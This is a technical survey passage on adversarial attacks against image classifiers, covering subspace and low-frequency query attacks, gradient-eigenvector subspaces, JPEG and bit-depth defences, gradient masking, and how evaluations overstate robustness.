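Two subspaces with the same number of dimensions can give an attacker very different chances of success. In a linear classifier with score w·x + b, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget who can only move along w does as well as a full-space attacker, because the best full-space perturbation points along w. An attacker who can only move along a single direction orthogonal to w also has a one-dimensional subspace, but cannot change the score at all.

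The dimension law that Godfrey and colleagues tested averages over such differences. In 2022, Dohmatob and colleagues proved bounds on attack success that depend on alignment rather than the dimension ratio.

### The fooling rate of a subspace

The bounds apply to a binary classifier that labels an input x positive if f(x) is above zero and negative otherwise. The fooling rate of a subspace V at budget ε is the share of positively classified inputs that some perturbation in V, of ℓ2 length at most ε, turns negative. This is the highest success rate that any attack restricted to V can achieve on those inputs at that budget.

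For a linear classifier, two quantities settle whether an input can be fooled. The margin, m(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂, where ∇f(x) is the gradient of f, is the distance to the decision boundary. Alignment is again the share of the gradient's length inside V. By the same reasoning as for the dimension law, an attack can succeed exactly when

m(x) ≤ alignment × ε.

In one example, each of an input's n = 150,528 coordinates is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the boundary passes through the origin. A random subspace of √n, or 388, dimensions has an alignment of about 0.05. An attack restricted to this subspace with a budget of 19.7, about 5% of a typical input's length, fools the model on about 68% of inputs.

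### Viable subspaces

A neural network's gradient changes from input to input, so a subspace may align well with it for some inputs and poorly for others. Dohmatob and colleagues call a subspace (α, δ)-viable if the alignment is at least α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the positively classified inputs, where δ is a fraction of inputs, not a perturbation.

A random d-dimensional subspace is viable with α = √(d/n) − t and δ = 2exp(−t²n/2), for any t between 0 and √(d/n). With 1% of the dimensions of an ImageNet image, setting t = 0.01 guarantees an alignment of at least 0.09 for 99.9% of inputs. The guarantee is much weaker on MNIST, where 1% is only about eight dimensions. Setting t = 0.05 there guarantees an alignment of at least 0.05 for only a quarter of inputs.

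An attacker who knows the model's gradients can choose a better subspace:

1. Compute the gradient at many inputs and scale each one to length 1. Call the results η.
2. Average the n × n matrices ηηᵀ.
3. Take the d eigenvectors of this average with the largest eigenvalues. They are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the average squared share of the gradient along its direction.

The eigenvalues sum to 1. If the top d sum to s, the average squared alignment of their span is s, and no other subspace of that dimension has a higher average. The span is viable with δ = (1 − s)/(1 − α²) for any α below √s, because the squared alignment is at most 1 for the well-aligned inputs and less than α² for the others. If a share δ of inputs has alignment below α, then s ≤ (1 − δ) + δα², which rearranges to δ ≤ (1 − s)/(1 − α²).

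If d/n is 1%, a random subspace captures about a tenth of the gradient's length. If the top 1% of eigenvalues sum to 0.9, then with α = 0.5 the formula gives δ = 0.1/0.75, or 0.133, so at least about 87% of inputs have half or more of their gradient's length inside the eigen-subspace.

Dohmatob and colleagues call the matrix a covariance, which normally means subtracting the average gradient first. Their experiments subtracted it, but their proof uses the matrix without subtraction. The guarantee still holds, because adding the average back can only increase the captured length. But subtracting the average can make the choice of directions worse. For a linear classifier, every gradient is the same, so subtraction leaves a matrix of zeros, which has no distinct top eigenvector.

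The directions also have to come from gradients, not from the images. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied two-layer networks trained on data in a low-dimensional subspace. They proved that standard training leaves these networks with large gradients perpendicular to that subspace. An attacker restricted to the directions in which the data vary would miss that weakness.

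### From alignment to guaranteed success

In a network, the gradient also changes as the perturbation grows. Dohmatob and colleagues limit this change with one of two smoothness assumptions. With either one, they also require the gradient to have length at least β for all but a fraction γ of the inputs.

One version assumes that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Let p be the length of the gradient's projection onto V. Moving a distance s along that projection lowers f by at least ps − Ls²/2. As long as s is no more than p/L, the second term is at most half the first, so f falls by at least ps/2. For budgets up to αβ/L, this gives

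fooling rate ≥ (share of inputs with m(x) ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ.

The other version assumes that the gradient changes by at most θ within a distance R. For budgets up to R,

fooling rate ≥ (share of inputs with m(x) ≤ (α − θ/β)ε) − δ − γ.

If V is random, both bounds apply to the average over V. The second bound holds only if the alignment α exceeds θ/β, so the gradient must change by less than 0.1β when the alignment is 0.1, and by less than 0.5β when it is 0.5. Better alignment therefore makes more of the perturbation budget effective and the guarantee less sensitive to curvature.

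The limit on the budget in the first version is necessary. If the negative region is a ball, an attacker who starts outside it and can move only within V may miss it at any budget. When f is convex, its graph never dips below its tangents, which also gives an upper bound on the fooling rate. If the alignment never exceeds α, that rate is at most the share of inputs with m(x) ≤ αε, so poor alignment does protect the model against attacks in V.

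For example, in a nearly linear model with γ = 0, a budget of 1 and margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, perturbations confined to a random 1% of the dimensions fool about 10% of inputs. For the eigen-subspace with s = 0.9, the bound at α = 0.5 guarantees a fooling rate of at least 50% − 13% = 37%, and the best choice of α raises this to about 52%. If alignment is unrelated to margin, however, the actual fooling rate is the average alignment, which is at least 90%. The bound is much lower because it allows for the worst case, in which the badly aligned inputs are the ones closest to the boundary.

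### How close the bounds came

Dohmatob and colleagues ran PGD in random subspaces of several dimensions against three small networks with 784 inputs. Two were two-layer networks on simulated data, one with random weights and one with only its output layer trained. The third was a fully trained LeNet that distinguished MNIST digits 0 and 8. The measured fooling rates were above the bounds in every case, and the true rates must be too, because PGD can only underestimate them. The same held for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for an adversarially trained LeNet, whose fooling rates were slightly lower.

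The researchers published plots but did not give numbers for the gaps. In the introduction, they describe the bounds as close to the measured rates, but in the appendix they concede that the bounds may be too conservative to serve as estimates for random subspaces of neural networks. They also computed the bounds with θ = 0 and R infinite, which assumes that each network's gradient never changes, so for a trained network the curves are predictions from a linear approximation, not guarantees. The proofs cover wide networks with random inner weights and two-layer networks whose weights barely change during training, but not fully trained networks in general.

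### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single vector that an attacker adds to every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that very small universal perturbations make leading image classifiers misclassify most natural images, and that they also work on networks other than the one used to compute them. Dohmatob and colleagues treat universal perturbations as the case d = 1. A one-dimensional subspace allows slightly more, since the attacker can change the vector's sign and length for each image, so the best attack within the subspace succeeds at least as often as the best universal perturbation along the same direction.

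The dimension law implies that random directions make very poor universal perturbations, so the success of universal perturbations suggests that gradients at different images share directions. Dohmatob and colleagues checked this by computing gradients at 1,000 inputs and adding the top eigenvector to the inputs in a separate test set. The largest eigenvalue was far above the rest for every model, and the fooling rate rose quickly with the perturbation budget.

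Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the input direction that most changes the values in one of a network's hidden layers. They used such directions to build universal perturbations from only 64 images, and these fooled networks on more than 60% of 50,000 images.

In one idealised case, a small step in any fixed direction moves most inputs out of the positive region. An earlier version of the paper by Dohmatob and colleagues considers inputs spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 that forms the whole positive region. A step of length ε in any fixed direction moves at least a fraction 1 − exp(−nε²/8) of them out of the ball. For n = 150,528, a step of 0.02 moves at least 99.9% of them out. This is consistent with the dimension law, because almost all the volume of such a ball lies within a distance of about 1/n of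 its surface, and the step needed is of order 1/√n, which is √n times as long. Natural images do not fill a ball evenly, so the result is weak evidence about real classifiers.

### Borrowing directions from other models

A query attacker can still compute the gradients of other models. In *Subspace Attack*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) first tested whether random subspaces help such an attacker. On CIFAR-10, with at most 2,000 queries per image, the results barely changed once the subspace had more than 500 of the 3,072 dimensions. With 2,000 dimensions, the attack failed on about 10% of images, roughly the same as in the full space.

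Subspaces spanned by the gradients of up to nine reference models did much better than random ones of equal dimension. They also captured more of the target's gradient, so the difference in success went with a difference in alignment. The final attack keeps a running estimate g of the target's gradient and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a reference model at random and compute its gradient u at the current image.
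2. Query the target at two points, one shifted slightly along g plus a multiple of u and one along g minus that multiple.
3. Add to g a multiple of u proportional to the difference in loss.
4. Move each pixel value according to the sign of g, then clip to the budget.

The table shows the share of images the model originally classified correctly on which each attack failed within 10,000 queries. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. NES estimates the gradient from random changes to the whole image. Bandits reuses earlier estimates. On ImageNet, it searches only 50×50-pixel perturbations, which it then enlarges.

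| Target | NES | Bandits | Subspace Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 19.3% | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| PNAS-Net, ImageNet | 38.5% | 12.1% | 4.2% |
| SENet, ImageNet | 17.9% | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Inception-v3 with adversarial training, ImageNet | 30.5% | 3.2% | 2.6% |

The Subspace Attack also needed fewer queries. Its successful attacks on the first Inception-v3 took an average of 462 queries, compared with 887 for Bandits and 1,427 for NES.

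All three attacks had to stay within the same ℓ∞ budget, so whenever one succeeded, a working perturbation was also available to NES. On the ordinary Inception-v3, NES must have missed one for at least 18.2% of images. Such misses can distort judgements about a defence, as the last row shows. Adversarial training raised Inception-v3's robust accuracy on these images from 19.3% to 30.5% when measured with NES, but only from 1.1% to 2.6% when measured with the Subspace Attack. Most of the apparent gain was an evaluation artefact, although the defence did make the model harder to break for an attacker using NES.

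The reference models for CIFAR-10 were trained on only 2,000 images, none of them from the target's training set. The attack had a failure rate of 9.6% when it used only these models' gradients. Yan and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.3% by randomly switching off parts of the reference models at each step, which produces more varied gradients. Adding random directions instead did not help much.

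The Subspace Attack restricts the directions it searches but, despite its name, does not confine the perturbation to a fixed subspace. The reference gradients change at every step, and taking signs moves the perturbation out of their span.

### Restricting the rank

Each colour channel of a perturbation is a matrix of numbers, and its rank is the number of linearly independent rows. A matrix of rank r or less can be written as the product of a tall matrix with r columns and a wide one with r rows. *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024) reports that PGD perturbations often have approximately low rank, and introduces an attack that optimises the two factors directly.

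Perturbations of rank r or less do not form a subspace, because the sum of two can have rank 2r. For example, changing a single pixel in one corner is a rank-1 perturbation, as is changing one in the opposite corner, but changing both has rank 2. The nesting inequality still applies, since it only requires one set to contain the other. Rank as a share of its maximum understates the share of free parameters. A 224×224 matrix of rank 22, about 10% of the maximum, has 22 × (224 + 224 − 22) = 9,372 free parameters, or 19% of the full 50,176. The set of perturbations of rank 28 or less contains whole subspaces, such as the low-frequency perturbations built from 28 × 28 waves.

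The researchers compared ten steps of this attack with ten steps of ordinary PGD on 5,000 images from each dataset. They counted an image as robust if the model's prediction did not change. The table gives robust accuracy for three of their ten models. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.25 for ImageNet. The low-rank attacks in the ℓ2 rows started from an FGSM perturbation.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ImageNet, adversarial training |
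|---|---|---|---|
| Full-space PGD | 1.8% | 69.8% | 39.9% |
| Rank 10%, same ℓ2 norm | 7.0% | 74.7% | 44.0% |
| Rank 50%, same ℓ2 norm | 1.0% | 71.1% | 42.6% |
| Rank 10%, same nuclear norm | 0.2% | 50.8% | 23.7% |
| Rank 50%, same nuclear norm | 0.1% | 65.1% | 29.6% |

At equal ℓ2 length, restricting the attack to 10% of the rank lowered its success rate by about four or five percentage points on these models. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the attack with half the rank had a success rate 0.8 points higher than full-space PGD, so full-space PGD must have missed working perturbations for at least 0.8% of images.

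The large gains in the last two rows come from limiting the perturbation's nuclear norm instead of its ℓ2 norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are its strengths along perpendicular directions. A low-rank perturbation has fewer nonzero singular values, so for the same sum its ℓ2 norm is larger. If the nonzero singular values are equal, having a tenth as many makes the ℓ2 norm √10, or about 3.2, times as large. These attacks could therefore use perturbations that the full-space attack's ℓ2 budget ruled out.

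The two nuclear-norm rows also show that the search at rank 50% was weak. Every perturbation allowed at rank 10% is also allowed at rank 50%, yet the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model still classified 65.1% of images correctly under the rank-50% attack, compared with 50.8% under the rank-10% attack. The rank-50% search must therefore have missed successful perturbations for at least 14.3% of images. This is probably because it spreads the perturbation over many singular directions, whereas in a linear model the best perturbation under a nuclear-norm budget uses only one per channel.

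### Learned subspaces in 2026

In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on a reference model's gradients for 9,000 images. They then modified existing query attacks to draw their random directions from the autoencoder's compressed space. On a bird species classifier, the learned directions reduced the median ℓ2 perturbation needed by HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the predicted class, from 2.64 to 0.82. At a perturbation budget of 2, robust accuracy fell from 66% to 20%. On an ImageNet classifier, the median fell less, from 1.63 to 1.07. Most of these comparisons used 100 images per model.

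The decoder that turns compressed directions back into images is nonlinear, so its outputs need not form a subspace. When Liu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a linear subspace, the top 9,024 principal components of the same kind of gradients, the attack did about as well as an unrestricted one. This result is a warning that a gradient eigen-subspace with roughly as many components as images can contain nearly all of the gradients it was built from and still miss much of the gradient at a new image or on a different model. The eigenvalue sum s predicts success only if the attacker estimates it on gradients not used to choose the subspace.

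Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that perturbations are inherently low-rank, based on the fact that the gradient at any one image is a combination of at most as many vectors as there are classes. But these vectors differ between images, so the proof does not show that a shared subspace exists.

*CIVA* (2026) extends the eigenvector approach to agents that act on video. It runs PGD on each frame of a recorded episode, using gradients from the agent's critic, the network that estimates how well the agent is doing. The top singular vectors of the resulting perturbations span the attack's subspace within the full space of 12,288 pixel values. Building this subspace requires white-box access to the target, which attacks based on reference models don't need.

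## Low-frequency search with few queries, and the compression defences it defeated

An attacker who has no other models to compute gradients on can still choose a subspace in advance. Guo and colleagues chose low frequencies in 2018, because these contain most of what defines a photograph's content and networks trained on photographs probably learn to respond to them. In their experiments, query attacks restricted to this subspace needed several times fewer queries. They also broke two defences that had stopped the same kind of attack when it used pixel noise.

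### Random noise at different frequencies

The first experiment used no optimisation. The researchers added random noise of a fixed ℓ2 length to 1,000 random ImageNet images and counted how often it made a ResNet-50 misclassify them. They varied r, the share of frequencies kept in each direction. Noise spread over all frequencies had the lowest success rate. The rate was highest at around r = 1/8, which leaves 2,352 of the 150,528 dimensions.

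This test measures how often perturbations of a given length in a subspace succeed, not the length of the shortest successful one. A subspace can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### What the restriction costs a white-box attack

To find short perturbations, Guo and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack, a white-box method that has no fixed budget. It minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and how far the model is from making an error. They restricted it by applying the DCT to each gradient and dropping the high-frequency coefficients.

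The table shows their results and also gives the mean squared errors as ℓ2 lengths. The last column gives the growth in length that the dimension law predicts for a random subspace of the same size.

| Share kept, r | Dimensions | Success rate | Mean squared error | ℓ2 length | Growth in length | Growth in a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 100% | 0.0000278 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
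| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.0000694 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 16 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 32 |

At 2,352 dimensions the attack still succeeded on every image, but the mean squared error was 2.5 times as large. The perturbation was therefore only 1.6 times as long, compared with 8 times for a random subspace. The error was slightly lower at 147 dimensions than at 588, probably because the average leaves out the 44% of images on which the attack failed. Guo and colleagues attribute these failures to the subspace being too small to contain a working perturbation. That is plausible, but a failed search does not prove that no such perturbation exists.

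For a linear classifier, growth by a factor of 1.6 corresponds to an alignment of 1/1.6, or about 0.63, compared with 0.125 for a random subspace of this size. 1/64 of the dimensions would hold about 40% of the gradient's squared length.

### Why random steps improve when the best step gets worse

In the same linear model, restricting perturbations to a subspace can weaken the best possible perturbation and still help a search. Suppose the classifier has weights w and the attacker takes a step of length ρ inside a d-dimensional subspace of the input space.

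- The best step changes the score by alignment × ‖w‖₂ × ρ.
- A step in a random direction typically changes it by alignment × ‖w‖₂ × ρ/√d, because only about 1/√d of its length points the right way.

Restricting the search to the low frequencies at r = 1/8 lowers the alignment from 1 to 0.63, so the best step loses 37% of its effect. But √d shrinks by a factor of 8, so a random step becomes about five times as effective (0.63 × 8).

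A random subspace of the same size offers no such gain, because its alignment also falls by a factor of 8 and the two changes cancel. This fits Yan, Guo and Zhang's earlier finding that random subspaces barely helped a query attack on CIFAR-10. A smaller space speeds up a blind search only if it keeps more of the gradient than a random subspace of the same size would.

The calculation is rough. It gives a gain of about 6.6 at r = 1/16, which would make that subspace better for random noise than r = 1/8, but the peak in the experiment was near 1/8. Networks are not linear at these distances, and the white-box figures for r = 1/16 may leave out the hardest images.

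### The boundary attack

Guo and colleagues then modified two existing query attacks. The first was the boundary attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It needs only the predicted class, and it works backwards, from a large perturbation to a small one:

1. Start from random noise that the model misclassifies, and use a short binary search to move it towards the original image.
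2. Add random noise to the current image, then rescale the perturbation so that the distance to the original does not grow.
3. Move a little closer to the original.
4. Query the model. Keep the new image if the model still gets it wrong, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Every discarded image wastes a query, so the number of queries the attack needs depends on how often random noise points in a useful direction. The low-frequency version changes only the noise in step 2. The attacker draws random coefficients for the slow waves, sets the others to zero and transforms the result back into pixels. If the starting image contains high frequencies, the attack shrinks them as it approaches the original image but never removes them completely, so the final perturbation may not lie entirely in the subspace.

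The attacker also has to choose r. Guo and colleagues ran the attack in parallel with r = 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, repeatedly dropping the less successful half of the runs to select a subspace for each image. No fixed value did best throughout. Runs in larger subspaces improved quickly for about 2,500 steps and then stalled, while those in smaller ones improved more slowly but eventually reached small perturbations.

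An attack counted as successful once the mean squared error fell below 0.001, which corresponds to a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 12.27. Among successful attacks, the median number of queries fell from 4,020 with pixel noise to 1,128 with low-frequency noise.

Part of this drop may come from using fewer queries per step rather than from the restriction to low frequencies. The pixel version used two queries per step, one after adding noise and one after moving closer. The low-frequency version used a fixed noise size and needed only one. If the pixel version could also have worked with one query per step, its median query count would have been about 2,010, and the low-frequency version would have been 1.8 times as fast instead of 3.6. Guo and colleagues do not report that comparison.

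Measured success also depends on the perturbation budget. The white-box attack found perturbations with lengths of about 2 in the full space and 3.2 in the low frequencies. If these are the shortest that work for an image, then at a budget of 2.5 a perfect attack succeeds in the full space but not in the low frequencies. At a budget of 12.27, both spaces contain working perturbations, so the restriction affects only how quickly a search finds one. A limit of 2,000 queries would have stopped the pixel attack before it succeeded on more than half of the images it eventually broke, so a comparison of success rates has to fix the number of queries as well as the budget.

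### The NES attack

The second attack was NES, which estimates the gradient for PGD from the model's scores. It adds many small random perturbations to the current image, multiplies each one by the loss it produces, and averages the results. In the low-frequency version, the perturbations again consist only of slow waves. The restriction was mild, since r = 1/2 keeps a quarter of the dimensions.

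This was a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the model outputs a wrong class the attacker chose beforehand. Both versions had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and up to 100,000 queries per image. Restricting the search to low frequencies lowered the median number of queries among successful attacks from 22,389 to 12,444 and raised the success rate from 94.7% to 98.6%.

By the nesting inequality, the pixel version must have missed working perturbations for at least 3.9% of images before it ran out of queries.

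### SimBA: the same search with two sets of directions

The boundary experiment changed the step rule along with the subspace. A cleaner comparison comes from SimBA, an attack that Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, designed to be as simple as possible. It starts with a list of perpendicular directions and goes through them in random order:

1. Take a direction that the attack has not used yet and add 0.2 times that direction to the image.
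2. Query the model. If the probability of the correct class has fallen, keep the change.
3. Otherwise, subtract the same amount instead and query again. If this doesn't help either, drop the direction.

Because the directions are perpendicular, the perturbation after T steps has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.2√T. The pixel version changes one colour value of one pixel at a time. The DCT version adds one wave at a time, starting with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and moving to slightly higher frequencies whenever those run out. The researchers tested both on 1,000 ImageNet images that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly.

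| | Pixels | Low-frequency waves |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class: median queries | 944 | 582 |
| Any wrong class: success rate | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Any wrong class: average ℓ2 length | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Chosen wrong class: median queries | 7,038 | 4,854 |
| Chosen wrong class: average queries | 7,899 | 8,824 |
| Chosen wrong class: success rate | 100% | 96.5% |

Whether perturbing low-frequency waves or pixels looks stronger depends on how many queries the attacker makes before stopping. The low-frequency version needed fewer queries on a typical image, but far more on some difficult ones. In the targeted attack, its median query count was therefore lower than the pixel version's, but its average was higher. After 60,000 queries, it had still failed on about 2.5% of images according to the paper's text, or 3.5% according to its table.

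Searching with waves is faster because a wave is more likely than a pixel change to lower the probability of the correct class. In a test on an ImageNet image, adding or subtracting a random wave did so 98% of the time, compared with 73% for a random pixel value, and the typical drop was steeper.

Guo, Gardner and colleagues suggest that the remaining images may have no working perturbation in the low frequencies. For attacks that accept any wrong class, the white-box result suggests that SimBA's search may be the cause instead. The Carlini-Wagner attack broke every image it tried at r = 1/8 on the same type of network, while SimBA uses each direction only once and never revises a step, so it can fail even where a solution exists. There is no such white-box result for targeted attacks, so either explanation could be right.

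The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10, where an image has only 3,072 values. Both versions succeeded on every image, with a median of 297 queries for pixels and 312 for waves. Searching only low frequencies is also not always best. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built a similar attack that searches several frequency bands. Combining the lowest band with some higher ones worked better than any single band and gave an average success rate of 99%.

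### Compression as a defence

If adversarial perturbations are mostly fine-grained noise, removing fine detail from every image should remove them. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposed JPEG compression for this purpose, on the reasoning that JPEG discards information people can't see and adversarial noise is usually invisible. The method needs no knowledge of the model or the attack, and almost every computer can already run it. A related defence reduces bit depth by rounding each colour value to one of a few levels.

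Guo and colleagues ran both versions of the boundary attack against a ResNet-50 defended by either JPEG compression at quality 75 or reduction to a bit depth of 3. They used only images that the model still classified correctly after the transformation. The pixel version made no progress against either defence. Without information about which defence was in use, the low-frequency version reduced the average mean squared error to about 0.001, the threshold for success, after 30,000 queries.

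Anyone testing with only the pixel version of the boundary attack would have concluded that compression stopped it, and most of that apparent gain would have been an artefact of the evaluation. The low-frequency perturbations were small enough to count as successes for the pixel version too, so the pixel search had missed them. The defences did increase the number of queries an attack needed. On the undefended model, half of the successful low-frequency attacks had needed no more than 1,128. Guo and colleagues give averages here instead of success rates, and one of their example images withstood both attacks.

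### How rounding hides a model's errors

JPEG divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks and applies the DCT to each block. It then divides each coefficient by a step size, which is larger for higher frequencies, and rounds the result to a whole number. At quality 75, the standard table for brightness has steps of about 5 to 8 for the lowest frequencies and 50 for the highest, for pixel values from 0 to 255. In most blocks the highest-frequency coefficients are close to zero, so rounding removes any change to them of less than 25.

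Suppose the boundary attack adds noise with an ℓ2 length of 2.45, a fifth of the success threshold. Leaving aside how JPEG converts colours, the two versions fare very differently:

- Pixel noise spreads this length over all 150,528 coefficients, about 1.6 brightness levels for each. That is far too little to change the fast coefficients and rarely enough to change the slow ones.
- Low-frequency noise at r = 1/8 concentrates the same length in 2,352 coefficients, about 13 levels for each. These waves are almost flat within a block, so most of the change falls on the block's slowest coefficients and survives the rounding.

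Bit-depth reduction has a similar effect. With 3 bits, the permitted levels are about 36 brightness steps apart, so a change of 1.6 steps usually leaves a pixel's rounded value unchanged. A smooth change pushes a few pixels in a textured patch over a rounding threshold, all in the same direction, so the patch's average brightness still changes.

The defence leaves the underlying network and its weaknesses unchanged. Rounding only makes the defended model give identical answers to many slightly different images. When rounding removes the attacker's noise, the boundary attack can still move closer to the original image, but once it reaches the decision boundary it can no longer step around it, and all its later queries are negative.

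Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found the same effect more generally. Putting a single preprocessing step in front of a classifier made leading query attacks up to seven times less effective. They say this is because most such steps make the system ignore some changes to its input.

### Gradient masking

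Rounding obstructs white-box attacks for the same reason. Its output is constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. A defence causes gradient masking if it leaves an attacker without useful gradients, whether or not adversarial examples still exist.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed ways around this. For a preprocessing step g in front of a network f, the simplest one relies on the fact that g(x) looks almost the same as x:

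1. Apply the real defence to the current image and run the network on the result.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at g(x), as if g had not changed the image at all.
3. Use this gradient for the next PGD step.

The method is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Its gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but following it over many steps still leads to an adversarial example. If the defence is randomised, the attacker also averages the gradient over many random draws.

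They tested these methods on the defences in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, which has the same first author as the low-frequency attack. The defences were cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, and two methods that rebuild the image from selected pixels or from patches of clean images. In that paper, the best defence kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest attack. The adapted attack reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget in the paper, and produced the attacker's chosen class every time.

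Seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The other two defences used adversarial training.

They also list warning signs, such as attacks without gradients doing better than attacks with them. One of the nine defences recodes each pixel value as a row of zeros and ones. An adversarially trained model with this defence had 80% accuracy against the designers' white-box attack but only 67% against a transfer attack. The adapted attack reduced accuracy to 30%. A restricted search that beats a full-space search is a similar warning, because in both cases the attacker with fewer options has done better.

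### Compression defences since 2018

JPEG is still a common baseline, and its results still depend on whether the attack accounts for it. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) tested it at quality 50 on four ImageNet models, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The table shows accuracy.

| | ResNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | DeiT-S | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 45.0% | 76.7% | 81.0% | 74.1% |
| PGD that ignores the compression | 41.3% | 37.6% | 19.1% | 35.5% |
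| PGD adapted to the compression | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the first model, JPEG seems to make PGD almost harmless, although compression alone greatly reduces the model's accuracy. In *MissClick* (2026), a study of attacks on models that find where to click on a screen, JPEG or a slight blur similarly reduced the attack success rate on one model from 75% to below 21%. *MissClick* warns that this does not establish robustness against an attack optimised through the preprocessing.

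A badly adapted attack can also hide errors. BPDA is useful when a defence has no usable gradient, but when it has one, the approximation discards information. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, examined a preprocessing defence called Sabre, whose evaluation code used BPDA even though the defence was differentiable. Removing BPDA, a one-line change, reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The original results had included about 93% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, a clear sign of trouble because that budget is large enough to turn any image plain grey.

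The same check applies to Guesmi and Shafique's own defence, a set of small learned filters that are differentiable by design. They emphasise 60.2% accuracy on ResNet-v2 under an attack that combines BPDA with averaging over the random choice of filter. Averaging alone, with the filters' real gradients, was the stronger attack on all four models. It lowered accuracy on ResNet-v2 to 53.8%, which is the better estimate of the defence's robustness.

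### TaFD: a frequency-based defence from 2026

Newer defences build frequency processing into the network instead of compressing the image first. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, wanted a single network to resist both norm-bounded perturbations, which tend to contain fast waves, and colour attacks, which shift the hue or brightness of large areas. Their defence has two stages:

1. A small classifier guesses which of six groups of attacks the input belongs to. The groups come from clustering known attacks by their frequency content.
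2. At several depths, the main network splits its internal values into frequencies, weights them with masks learned for that group, and sends the result to a set of filters trained for it.

The whole system is adversarially trained on every type of attack in the evaluation. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34, it averaged 31.9% robust accuracy over seven attacks, compared with 25.6% for the best alternatives. FACE, an earlier defence based on frequency compression, averaged 1.6% in the same comparison and had 0% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack.

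Two of the seven attacks are versions of APGD, with 100 steps and budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. The other five are colour attacks with the same settings as in training. Most of the average therefore measures resistance to attacks the network was trained against. Against the ℓ∞ attack alone, TaFD kept 13.6% accuracy, while a competing method with a much worse average kept 25.5%.

The frequency processing itself contributed little. Without it, average accuracy fell by 2.5 points, to 29.4%. More than half of that difference came from the ℓ2 attack, where accuracy fell from 33.8% to 23.6%. Accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack rose from 13.6% to 15.1%.

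Sending each input to one group of filters creates a sudden switch, which can mask gradients much as rounding does. Xie and colleagues therefore used BPDA with a smooth substitute for the switch. They also tried an adaptive attack meant to fool both the first-stage classifier and the main network. It often made the classifier choose the wrong group, but it did not lower robust accuracy any further than the ordinary attack did.

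They infer that misleading the classifier weakens a perturbation. They also give another possible reason, that the two goals pull the search in different directions. If so, the result reflects the attack more than the defence. A more direct test would fix each of the six routes in turn, run PGD through it, and check whether the finished image still fools the complete system.

The paper reports no query attacks, no transfer attacks and no norm-bounded attacks restricted to low frequencies. The last would be particularly informative because the first-stage classifier could misclassify a smooth perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget as a colour attack and send it to filters trained mostly on other kinds of perturbation. The adaptive attack gives some evidence that such errors are harmless, but nobody seems to have searched for these perturbations directly.

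*DIGN* (2026), a defence that adds noise and then filters the image, is supported by more varied evidence. On CIFAR-10 it kept 75.8% accuracy under an adapted BPDA attack and 75.7% under Square, a query attack. Square had 5,000 queries per image and averaged 20 predictions per query. Masked gradients alone would not explain the Square result, because Square uses no gradients. But the BPDA attack took only 20 steps and replaced the filter's gradient with an approximation, the same choice that had made Sabre look robust.

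## The 2017 NeurIPS competition defences under low-frequency attack

A low-frequency attack searches fewer dimensions than a full-space attack, and those dimensions are all low-frequency. Guo and colleagues changed both factors at once, so their experiments could not show which one made query attacks faster. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) separated the two factors and examined when low-frequency attacks beat full-space ones. They attacked the four best defences from a 2017 NeurIPS competition in which teams defended ImageNet classifiers against each other's attacks.

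### Four masks of equal size

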